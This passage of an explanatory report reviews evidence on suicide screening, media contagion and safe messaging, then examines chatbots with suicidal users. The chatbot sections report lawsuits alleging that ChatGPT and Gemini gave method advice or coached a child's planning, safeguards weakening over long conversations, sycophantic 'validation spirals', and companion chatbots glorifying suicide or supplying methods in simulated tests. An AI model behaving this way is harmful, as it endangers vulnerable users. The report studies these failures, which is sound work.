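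The "I" applies only to people who have no diagnosed mental health condition and show no signs of depression or suicide risk, so it doesn't cover a patient who has just said that life isn't worth living. The task force also recommends screening adults and adolescents aged 12 to 18 for depression. Many depression questionnaires include a question about suicidal thoughts, so doctors who follow this advice will often ask about suicide anyway. The two positions are consistent because the evidence of benefit from depression screening comes from finding and treating depression.

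The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention disagreed with the finding on young people while it was still a draft. In *AFSP issues statement urging screening for youth suicide risk*, the foundation complained that the draft conflicted with recent expert recommendations and could make doctors doubt the importance of screening. It worked with the American Academy of Pediatrics to identify weaknesses in the report. The task force kept the finding. The foundation has a point about how doctors may read an "I" rating, but expert recommendations can't replace the missing trials.

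For a question to prevent a suicide, the person has to answer honestly, someone has to respond, and the response has to work. O'Connor and colleagues found good evidence that a response can work in high-risk adults, for whom psychotherapy cut the risk of a suicide attempt or self-harm by 32% compared with usual care. In adolescents they found no reduction (relative risk 0.99, interval 0.75 to 1.31). By 2022 the task force had 16 trials of treating suicide risk in young people, but those that looked at outcomes such as deaths and hospital visits were too small to show whether treatment reduced them.

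The evidence for teaching young people about suicide is better than the evidence for screening them. In *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, Morken, Dahlgren and colleagues (2020) compared systematic reviews of many kinds of prevention. They had moderate confidence that school programs that teach students and staff about suicide prevent suicidal thoughts and attempts in the short term. They classed the benefits and harms of screening young people as unknown. Their conclusion about screening is not fully independent of the task force's, because O'Connor and colleagues' review was among their sources.

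### The size of harm the trials exclude

Combining the New York and London trials, weighted by precision, gives an odds ratio of 1.22, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.72. This estimate is rough because one trial measured suicidal thoughts and the other measured a milder feeling that life is not worth living. If 4 people in 100 would have had suicidal thoughts without being asked, between about 3.5 and 6.7 in 100 could have them after being asked.

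At the usual 95% confidence level, the New York trial rules out a set of questions giving suicidal thoughts to one extra teenager in 20 within two days, but not to one in 50. The London trial rules out an effect on one depressed adult in seven after two weeks, but not on one in ten. Neither trial rules out a 50% increase in the rate it measured, and neither could have detected even a doubling of suicide attempts.

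## Which kinds of suicide content do cause harm?

The trials of asking about suicide found no clear harm, but there is more evidence that some other kinds of communication cause harm. Suicides increase in the weeks after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, because young men across Europe reportedly imitated the hero's suicide.

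### News of celebrity deaths

More than 150 studies have examined the effects of media reports of suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled the better ones, which compared the number of suicides before and after the reports. Across 14 studies of reports on celebrity suicides, suicides rose by 13% (95% interval 8% to 18%), typically over about four weeks. When reports named the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%; 11 studies).

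Researchers can't randomly assign celebrity suicides, so a later rise in suicides could always have another cause. But the deaths come at unpredictable times, and it would be an odd coincidence if suicides were already about to rise each time. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily figures from South Korea and found that suicides rose 16.4% within a day of the reports. The effect was stronger among people of the same gender as the celebrity. A slow change such as a recession would not produce either pattern.

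The size of the effect is less certain. Small studies that found little effect seem to be missing from the literature, which would inflate the average. Three of the 14 studies covered the death of the actor Robin Williams, and keeping only the best of them lowers the estimate to 10%. The rise in suicides was also larger in studies of entertainers (17%) than in studies of other celebrities (8%). *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, cites a study of 109 celebrity deaths in Japan, after which suicides rose by only 4.7%. Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, note that suicides did not rise significantly after the death of the singer Kurt Cobain.

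Even a 13% rise in suicides adds only a tiny risk for any one person. At the 2009 US rate of 11.8 suicides per 100,000 people a year, it would mean about 1.3 extra deaths per million people in a month, or about 400 in the whole country. Researchers can detect such a small effect only because they count deaths in entire populations. The trials that asked people about suicide had a few hundred or a few thousand participants and would have missed it. So the two bodies of research aren't enough by themselves to prove that asking about suicide is safer than reporting on it. To argue that, we need to know what makes some reports harmful and whether a question has the same features.

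Ordinary news about suicide had no measurable effect across five studies. Each additional article was associated with 0.2% more suicides (interval from 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more). Because this estimate is for a single article, even a small effect could add up. If the true effect were at the upper limit and compounded, 20 extra articles would raise suicides by 17% (1.008^20). The researchers also counted all kinds of articles together, so harmful and helpful ones may have canceled out.

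### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On March 31, 2017, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a 17-year-old girl who kills herself and leaves behind tapes blaming the people around her. The series showed her death in graphic detail, which its creators believed would deter viewers from suicide. It also portrayed seeking help as futile and suggested that her suicide might benefit others. Suicide prevention organizations objected, and Netflix cut the suicide scene two years later.

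Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, compared US suicide rates after the show's release with the rates expected from earlier years. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the rate in April was 29% higher than expected (9% to 53%), and the researchers estimated 195 extra deaths by the end of the year. They found no significant rise among adults. Homicides of young people did not rise, which makes it less likely that a general social change caused the increase in suicides. But the increase was statistically clear only in boys, although the researchers had expected girls to react most.

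Romer (2020) reexamined the same data in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*. Suicide among teenage boys had been increasing for years and increased especially fast in 2017. After removing that trend, he found that the suicide rate among boys was no higher in April than in March, when the series was available only on the last day.

Bridge and colleagues blamed the advertising, because a trailer had been out since March 1. Romer (2020) replied in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* that a trailer was unlikely to do as much harm as the series itself, and that Google searches about suicide had not risen noticeably until April. He later examined weekly figures and found that adolescent suicides normally increase from March to April, following the school year. Bridge and colleagues had adjusted for seasonal changes, but they had only four earlier springs from which to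 estimate them.

Romer's argument is stronger, at least for the later months. Of the 195 extra deaths, 137 came after April, but Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, who studied the same release in 2019, found negligible social media interest in the series after June. The published interval for the extra deaths, 168 to 222, is also far too narrow. It reflects only the random variation in a simple count of 195, but 195 is the difference between about 1,350 actual deaths and a forecast. Random variation in the 1,350 alone would widen the interval to roughly 120 to 270, and errors in the forecast would widen it further.

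Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues studied only the first three months and people aged 10 to 19. They estimated 66 extra suicides among males, a rise of 12% (3% to 22%), and 37 among females, a rise of 22% (7% to 36%). The percentage rise was larger among females, as one would expect from a story about a girl, but the intervals overlap too much to confirm a difference.

The most convincing evidence concerns self-harm rather than deaths. In *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*, Felton (2023) estimated that US girls aged 10 to 19 made 1,297 more emergency visits for self-harm in April 2017 than they would have without the series, a rise of 14% (6.5% to 23%). The rise lasted two months and did not appear in boys. Visits involving the method shown in the series were unusually common. Since fewer than 1% of self-harm visits end in death, such a rise could easily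 have little visible effect on the suicide figures for girls. Felton acknowledges that the estimate is probably somewhat biased, because any forecast depends on assumptions. But a general upward trend would not explain why the rise came just after the release and mainly in the group most like the character who dies by suicide.

There is little evidence on other fiction. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only 12 usable studies. Six of them measured suicides, and only two of those six were of acceptable quality. Both were about *13 Reasons Why* and were led by members of the review team. Their combined estimate was an 18% rise in suicides (interval 9% to 27%). The two acceptable studies of suicide attempts gave a combined estimate of a 33% rise, but the interval ran from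 a 16% fall to a 109% rise.

One of the studies of suicide attempts examined hospital visits after an episode of the British hospital drama *Casualty*. According to Guinovart and colleagues, visits for the kind of self-harm shown in the episode rose by 17% the next week, and 20% of the patients said the program had influenced their decision.

Some viewers of *13 Reasons Why* may have benefited. Guinovart and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of the series, and some reported less stigma and more willingness to seek help or discuss mental health. In a survey that Romer and others ran around the second season, some vulnerable viewers who watched all of it were less suicidal afterward than people who watched none, while those who stopped partway did worse. But viewers chose whether to continue, and people who were already getting worse may have been the most likely to stop.

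### Method information and encouragement

After a celebrity's suicide, deaths by the same method rise more than deaths by other methods. The total number of suicides also rises, so the increase can't be explained only by people who would have died anyway choosing a different method.

Method information is probably not the whole explanation either. If the celebrity's method normally accounts for a quarter of all suicides, a 30% increase in those deaths would raise the total by 7.5%, and the rest of the 13% increase would have to come from other methods. This calculation is rough because the two percentages come from partly different studies, but it suggests that leaving out the method would make a report safer but not harmless.

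Most adults already know about the methods in these reports, and the news just makes a method come to mind more easily in a crisis. Detailed information about a method that few people know can do more damage. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases, including some in Asia, in which detailed coverage contributed to more deaths by the method described. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues' review of news reports excluded studies of newly emerging methods, so the 30% figure does not include them.

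A chatbot can give more specific information than a newspaper and adapt it to the person asking. Nobody has measured how much this adds to the risk. But very few legitimate conversations need details about suicide methods, so users lose little if a chatbot withholds them.

The evidence on online self-harm content is weaker. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* cites a review of 46 studies of internet use and self-harm, which found both protective and harmful effects. The harmful effects most often involved internet addiction, heavy use, or exposure to content about self-harm or suicide. People who already hurt themselves are more likely to seek out images of self-injury, so a survey that finds more self-harm among viewers of such images doesn't show which came first.

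Websites that encourage suicide are even harder to study, because many of their visitors are probably suicidal before they arrive, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign people to read them. The argument for forbidding encouragement therefore has to depend less on measured effects. Encouragement could contribute to a death and has no good use that would justify the risk, so a developer can forbid it without waiting for a trial.

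### Stories of people who survived

News can also do some good. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* describes a 2010 finding by Niederkrotenthaler and other researchers that suicides decreased after reports about people who had considered suicide but got through the crisis. They called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to take his own life until others persuade him not to.

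*Is the narrative the message?* describes a similar pattern. Suicides declined over time after reports with protective stories, increased after reports with harmful ones, and hardly changed after reports with neither. This may be why studies that count every article about suicide find no effect.

But newspapers don't publish hopeful stories at random. An editor may be more likely to run one in a quiet month, when no celebrity has just died. Randomized trials avoid this problem. For example, in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) showed 148 teenagers a video about a boy who overcame suicidal thoughts by getting help, and 151 others a video unrelated to mental health. They questioned both groups before the video, immediately afterward and four weeks later.

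Taken together, trials suggest that coping stories reduce suicidal thoughts. According to *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality*, a meta-analysis found that people vulnerable to suicide benefited most. These are the people companies worry about when they restrict the topic. However, the trials measured thoughts rather than attempts, and most participants came from the general population and were not in crisis.

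The hip-hop artist Logic named a song after the phone number of Lifeline, a US crisis service. *Is the narrative the message?* reports that calls to Lifeline rose sharply and that suicides fell in the periods when people discussed the song most on social media. This evidence has the same weakness as the studies of celebrity deaths, since something else may have changed at the same time. But anyone who accepts those studies as evidence of harm should give some weight to this one as evidence of benefit. The extra calls suggest that the song could have helped by leading people to contact Lifeline.

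These results are less independent than they might appear from the number of papers, because Niederkrotenthaler co-wrote the 2010 study, both meta-analyses of media portrayals, one of the main studies of *13 Reasons Why* and the trial of the teenagers' video. This is no reason to reject the findings, but confirmation by other teams would strengthen the evidence more than another paper from the same group.

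### Lessons about suicide in schools

Studies of school programs come closer than studies of news or fiction to testing the effect of discussion itself. In these programs, adults talk about suicide for an hour or more with teenagers who did not ask to hear about it, and researchers can randomly assign classes to have the lesson now or later.

In a 1990 study, Shaffer and colleagues examined how teenagers who had attempted suicide responded to early school programs about suicide. The study fed a long-standing fear that the lessons could harm emotionally vulnerable students. As late as 2005, Wellbery wrote that some school programs had no benefit and might do harm.

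The largest trial with detailed results is more encouraging. *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* (Aseltine, James and colleagues, 2007) covered 4,133 students at nine US high schools. The program, Signs of Suicide, includes a video with acted scenes of depressed and suicidal people and interviews with real people whose lives suicide has affected. Students discuss the video and score their own answers to a depression questionnaire. They learn to treat signs of suicide in themselves or a friend as an emergency and to tell a responsible adult.

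About half of the students took the program in the fall, and the rest took it after the study ended. Three months after the fall program, 3.0% of the students who had taken it reported attempting suicide in those three months, compared with 4.6% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.63, and the published standard error implies a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.86.

The result for suicidal thoughts is more relevant to the question of harm. About 10.1% of the students who took the program had seriously considered suicide in those three months, compared with 11.5% of the others (odds ratio 0.84, confidence interval about 0.69 to 1.03). The improvement could be due to chance, but the interval is consistent with at most a very small average increase. In the New York trial of asking about suicide, the interval reached 2.00. The Signs of Suicide results are therefore probably the best evidence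 that a well-designed discussion of suicide does not make teenagers more suicidal on average.

The fall in attempts is harder to interpret. Students who had just learned that a suicide attempt is an emergency may have been more reluctant to report one. The program also did not lead more students to seek help, which was one of its aims, so it is unclear how it would have prevented attempts.

The sample of 4,133 people in Blades and colleagues' review almost certainly comes from this trial. The lower odds of suicidal behavior in that review are therefore probably due more to these lessons than to any screening question.

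*Addressing help-seeking, stigma and risk factors for suicidality in secondary schools* (Grosselli, Knappe and colleagues, 2024) describes another large trial, conducted in several countries. Youth Aware of Mental Health, a program that teaches the students themselves, reduced suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts. QPR training and a screening program, which both look for students at risk, did not.

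Grosselli and colleagues also ran their own trial of a three-hour program called HEYLiFE, with 745 students in Dresden. Immediately afterward, the students knew more about suicide and were less afraid of a suicidal classmate, but they felt less sympathy for such a classmate and wanted to keep more distance. At the later follow-up, all the differences from the comparison group were favorable.

Both results are uncertain because the immediate one had no comparison group and the pandemic disrupted the follow-up. Students who took the program answered the final survey an average of 282 days after the first, compared with 160 days for the others. Still, the researchers looked for unwanted effects, which they say evaluations of school programs rarely do. Harm may therefore be more common in these programs than published reports suggest.

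### What media guidelines advise

Advice on how to communicate about suicide without doing harm is often called safe messaging. The best-known version is the media guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention, last updated in 2023.

Eight of its 14 recommendations are prohibitions. Journalists should not describe the method or the location, publish details of a suicide note, or use photographs, recordings or social media links. They should not give suicide stories the most prominent position, repeat them unduly or write sensational headlines. They also should not romanticize suicide, present it as a solution to problems or reduce it to a single cause.

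Under the other six recommendations, journalists should explain the facts about suicide, say where to find help, and tell stories of people who coped. They should also take particular care when reporting celebrity deaths or interviewing bereaved people, and recognize that the subject may affect journalists themselves. None of the 14 recommendations is to avoid the subject, so a developer who follows them would restrict certain kinds of content rather than the whole topic.

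Scotti Requena and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of what happened after 11 countries or regions introduced guidelines like these. Articles became 33% more likely to leave out the method and 56% more likely to give readers accurate facts. The evidence on suicides is much weaker. Only three studies counted them. Together they showed a 3% fall, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise.

The largest fall was in Austria, especially in regions where the people who wrote the guidelines worked closely with journalists. The Canadian guidelines were less successful, and some journalists there opposed them. Because a country normally introduces all its recommendations together, such studies can't show which ones prevent deaths. Each recommendation is based mostly on the research on harmful and protective stories.

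### What a question or a supportive reply has in common with harmful content

The table compares a direct question about suicidal thoughts, and a supportive reply to someone who discloses them, with five features of media stories.

| Feature | Evidence that it matters | Present in a question? | Present in a supportive reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method detail | Fairly strong | No, if it names no method | Only if the chatbot adds it |
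| Glamour | Suggestive, but rarely tested alone | No | Only if it makes death sound appealing |
| Repetition | Weak | Yes, if the chatbot keeps asking | Yes, in long or frequent conversations |
| Identification with the dead person | Moderate | No | Only if it tells such a person's story |
| Hope | Moderate, and protective | Very little | Yes, if done well |

Clinicians often ask suicidal people whether they have a plan. The answer may include a method, but it is one the person already knows. A chatbot can ask the same question without suggesting methods, and respond without adding details.

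The effect of glamour is hard to isolate because harmful stories tend to combine several of these features. *13 Reasons Why* had a dramatic death, a sympathetic heroine, an explicit scene and the message that help was useless. A plain question about suicide has none of these features, but a chatbot playing a character in a tragic romance could combine them all, even if the user began by asking for support.

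People react more strongly to the suicides of entertainers and of celebrities of their own gender, which suggests that identifying with the person who died matters. A question such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is about the user's own life. It contains nobody to identify with and no story in which death solves a problem.

Repetition is the only one of these features that questions about suicide can easily share. Studies of repeated questioning found little sign of harm over several weeks, but most of them asked people about their thoughts at set times. A chatbot might go over the same despair with a user every night, which is closer than a brief weekly survey to what the guidelines warn journalists about.

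Asking a suicidal person about suicide gives them little reason for hope on its own, so the evidence for protective effects applies mainly to what a chatbot says afterward. The fit is still imperfect, because the best results come from stories by people who have been through a suicidal crisis. A chatbot has no such experience and should not invent one, but it can pass on what survivors have said about how they got through theirs.

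## Can a chatbot that engages make a suicidal person worse?

A screening form ends after its last question, but a chatbot has to reply to whatever the user writes next, and its replies can do harm. In simulated conversations, some popular chatbots encouraged suicidal users, and several families have blamed chatbots for a relative's death. But nobody has measured how many real users get worse or better after discussing suicide with a chatbot.

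### How far the studies of asking carry over

Researchers who studied the effects of asking about suicide asked volunteers fixed questions, usually with staff ready to act on the answers. A chatbot conversation meets few of those conditions.

| Condition | Studies of asking | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A few minutes at a time | Sometimes hours, resumed night after night |
| Wording | Fixed in advance | Different for every user |
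| Who leads | The researcher | Mostly the user |
| Who asks | An interviewer, a form or an automated prompt | A machine |
| Reply to the answer | Little or none, unless the person is at risk | A reply to every message, often an agreeable one |
| Follow-up | Staff who assess risk and arrange help | Usually a crisis number |
| Participants | Volunteers, few of them in acute crisis | Anyone, at any hour |

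Whether a person or a machine asks the question probably matters little. The New York students answered a written survey, and the Missouri children got their questions by text or email. If a chatbot responds to a worrying remark by asking once, in plain words, whether the user is thinking about suicide, it is doing much the same thing as those researchers. The finding that such questions cause no large harm over the next few days should therefore apply fairly well to chatbots.

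A chatbot's lack of follow-up matters more. The London researchers assessed patients who seemed to be at risk and pointed them to help. A chatbot can do that within the conversation, but it usually can't check the next day whether the person is safe. Saltz and Leibowicz note that clinicians, unlike AI systems, accept a duty of care and follow legal rules about when they must act. Clinicians can also ask about past suicide attempts and self-injury, the strongest predictors of suicide, while most AI systems have no access to a user's history.

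The studies of asking people about suicide did not test how replies affect them. A questionnaire contains no replies that could comfort people, dispute what they say or agree that their situation is hopeless.

### Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg

The best-known allegation of harm concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose parents accuse ChatGPT of giving him specific advice on how to kill himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family sued in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They also allege that OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The complaint therefore faults OpenAI for letting the conversations continue as well as for providing information about methods.

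In its court response that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). The company wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

These facts would not settle the case even if both sides accepted them. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still write something dangerous. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to argue that Raine would have lived without ChatGPT, but it would also have made him more vulnerable to a bad reply.

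In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine's case with other suits against OpenAI, 13 in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Raine's death.

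State attorneys general filed eight more suits against OpenAI on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they promoted or assisted with suicide, or failed to discourage it. Private plaintiffs also sued OpenAI that day, and one of their cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* covers a North Carolina couple's allegation that Gemini, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide.

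Sophie Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) tells her story. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, had left her job and become anxious and then depressed. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist, parents and best friend had not known that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry on Rottenberg's laptop.

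ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line to her, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to a trained human who can get them into care.

Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If she's right, a chatbot could do harm just by being easier to talk to than a therapist, even if it wrote nothing dangerous. But even before chatbots existed, many suicidal people told no one. Without Harry, Rottenberg might have told her therapist or stayed silent.

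### What a single death can show about cause

A death after conversations about suicide is not in itself evidence that the conversations caused it. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 81,000 of the 900 million weekly users that NPR cites for ChatGPT would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have told it how they felt.

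The known cases are also a skewed sample. When someone dies, the family may find the conversations and go to court, but a person who talked to a chatbot on a bad night and felt better has no reason to tell anyone. A developer therefore can't determine from the number of lawsuits whether engaging does more harm than good.

A chat log gives investigators an exact record of what the chatbot wrote, which they lack for most private conversations. If the log contains instructions or encouragement for suicide, the safeguards failed, whether or not the chatbot contributed to the death, and the developer should fix them without waiting for a second case.

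It is much harder to conclude from one log that the chatbot should not have discussed suicide at all, because that requires knowing what the person would have done if it had refused. A court may decide that ChatGPT was a cause of Raine's death. That ruling would deserve weight as a judgment about one teenager and one version of a product, but it would not show how discussing suicide with a chatbot affects the average suicidal user.

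### Why long conversations are riskier

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), acknowledging that its safeguards work best in short exchanges. It wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. This weakness is serious because the users who talk to a chatbot longest may include those with nobody else to talk to.

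OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how the company has since trained the model to use earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request. The company also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious concerns from one conversation to the next. In its own tests of long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, safe responses "improved by 50%".

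OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate of safe responses, but ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of these tests before the update. If safe responses became 1.5 times as common, they made up at most two-thirds of responses before (100 / 1.5 = 67). If OpenAI meant an increase of 50 percentage points, they made up at most half. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so ChatGPT presumably did better in ordinary conversations.

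Results depend heavily on the choice of test. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's earlier claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations. A model that already gave safe responses 95% of the time could not have improved by half on the same test.

Chatbots may also become worse at detecting danger as a conversation continues. In a study cited by the teenage safety evaluation SAFE-Teen, Kalinich and colleagues found that language models detected suicidal thoughts less accurately in deeper conversations.

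### When a chatbot agrees too much

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Chatbots therefore tend to agree with users, a problem often called sycophancy. This is dangerous when a user believes that everyone would be better off without him, because the chatbot may reinforce that belief.

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) looked for this kind of failure in three small open-source mental health chatbots. When asked directly about suicide in a single message, the chatbots gave appropriate crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. The researchers then had another model play a patient over many turns, while a search program looked for routes to a bad outcome. It found 67, of which 19 were of the most common type, the "validation spiral", in which the chatbot kept telling the patient that the hopelessness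 was understandable and never offered another way to see the situation.

Each reply in such a spiral can seem kind. A friend who hears "I don't see the point anymore" might well begin by acknowledging how painful that is. But it becomes a problem when the tenth reply still only acknowledges the pain. Three mental health practitioners reviewed transcripts of this pattern. All three found it concerning, and they rated its severity 3.8 out of 5 on average.

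The program was searching for failures, so the 67 routes don't show how often failures occur. One of the simulated patient's possible moves was to express more distress, so its deepening hopelessness may have come from the search and not from the chatbot's sympathy. The study shows that a chatbot can keep agreeing with a despairing user, but not that a real user would get worse as a result.

A validation spiral poses a different risk from those examined in studies of asking about suicide, because a neutral question doesn't endorse any answer. The spiral is closer to the fiction that portrays help as futile, except that the story is about the user.

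### SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), the largest recent test of chatbots with teenagers, simulated users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios covering suicide, self-harm, medical advice, emotional dependence and other problems. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots, producing 32,555 conversations. Another model then judged the replies against 22 safety criteria.

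Each conversation could split into versions that were identical up to some point. For example, if the chatbot suggested talking to a parent, the teenager agreed in one version and refused in another. The researchers also ran every scenario with and without a "teen-aware" prompt, which included the user's age and instructions to put safety first, discourage dependence and encourage support from trusted people.

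Without the prompt, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. With it, they failed 24.9%. The fall covers all 22 criteria, most of which have nothing to do with suicide, and it was very uneven:

| Failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Missing indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
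| Not responding properly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

These rates are higher than the share of individual conversations that went wrong, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario. For example, a chatbot with an independent 20% chance of failing each of three versions would fail the criterion 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). In the comparisons between teenagers who accepted and declined help, the chatbots failed about 20% to 24% of the time without the prompt.

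The "indirect risk" criterion applies when a teenager shows warning signs without mentioning suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz's examples are feeling like a burden and feeling disconnected from others. The self-harm criterion requires the chatbot to check for injury and suicidal intent when a user has recently hurt themselves. On both criteria, chatbots failed mostly by doing too little. A topic restriction would not help a teenager who never mentions suicide, and it could prevent the chatbot from asking the question the clinicians wanted it to ask.

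Nine of the chatbots saved their reasoning, which Mock and colleagues used to look for where replies went wrong. In the first exchange, the reasoning identified a warning sign as a safety concern 69% of the time, and in nearly all other cases it mentioned the detail without identifying the danger. When the reasoning identified a risk but did not include a plan for every step the criterion required, the reply failed 58% of the time, compared with 14% when every step was planned, though the fully planned replies may have come from easier cases.

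In 6% of cases, the chatbot identified a risk but skipped or delayed a required step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. This is another form of over-agreement. Respecting a refusal is often reasonable, but a good counselor who hears "I don't want to tell anyone" would still find out whether the teenager was safe.

When the simulated teenagers pushed back against a chatbot's limits, failures rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points for mental health diagnosis, medication advice and substance misuse. When they refused outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it. A short prompt can therefore protect some limits well, though this one did not help with indirect suicide risk.

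The judging is a weakness. The judge agreed with most of the clinicians on 91% of ratings in a sample, but most of those ratings concerned whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of replies was only moderate (0.66, where 1 is perfect) and was measured on 58 ratings. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves about how to assess risk actively without introducing new concerns, which is the old worry that asking about suicide could plant the idea. A stricter or more lenient group would have produced a different failure rate.

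### Companion chatbots in a simulated crisis

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or other character, and their makers have a commercial interest in long relationships. Liao, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) compared companion chatbots with general-purpose ones in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the team works at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency.

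The researchers invented six suicidal users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and created two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. A language model played each version ten times with each of eight chatbots, for a total of 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Unlike SAFE-Teen, the study tested products the public uses. Three of the eight chatbots were characters on Character.AI, including one designed to bully.

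Another model flagged nine kinds of harmful behavior, including validating harmful beliefs, glorifying suicide, giving methods and taking the place of professional care. One reply could get several flags. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five flags.

| Chatbot | Five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
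| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the safest two chatbots got at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. But the gap between 92.5% and 10.0% is very large, even though the chatbots held conversations of the same length with the same simulated users. How a chatbot engages evidently matters a great deal, because if engaging with a suicidal user were harmful in itself, one would expect the products' results to be more alike.

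The two groups diverged further when the user had a plan. GPT-5.5's share of conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average rose from 6 flags per conversation to 18. In 170 of the 240 companion conversations with a user who had a plan, the chatbot glorified suicide, moved the user toward it or provided methods. These results, from data Liao and colleagues collected between May and July, show that NPR had been too optimistic about these products when it reported in August that most companies' chatbots no longer encouraged suicide or advised on means.

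Chatbots that recognized a crisis did not always respond safely. Grok fully recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations but still performed badly. The companion chatbots often responded without judgment, but among users without a plan, they gave crisis referrals far less often than the general-purpose chatbots (5.4% compared with 82.9%). A developer who checks only whether a chatbot notices suicidal users and sounds warm would miss most of these failures.

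The exact percentages may be inaccurate. Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but Liao and colleagues do not report checking the model's ratings of actual conversations against human ratings. The rating model was also made by OpenAI and may have favored the OpenAI model it rated, though favoritism can't explain the whole pattern, since Anthropic's chatbot scored best. The bullying character's results are weak evidence about typical companions, but "Best Friend" did about as badly.

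Both this study and SAFE-Teen measured what chatbots wrote, and a simulated user can't get better or worse the way a person can. Neither study included human friends or counselors, some of whose replies would also be flagged. The results are strong evidence that some products behave dangerously, but they can't be used to estimate how many people have been harmed.

### Evidence that chatbots help

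Many people already use chatbots for support. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. It also cites a *JAMA Pediatrics* study in which as many as one in five teenagers and young adults did so. These figures show that people want this kind of help, but they don't measure whether it works.

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built. Michael Heinz and his Dartmouth colleagues reported the results in 2025. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. By the end, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points among users with depression and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list.

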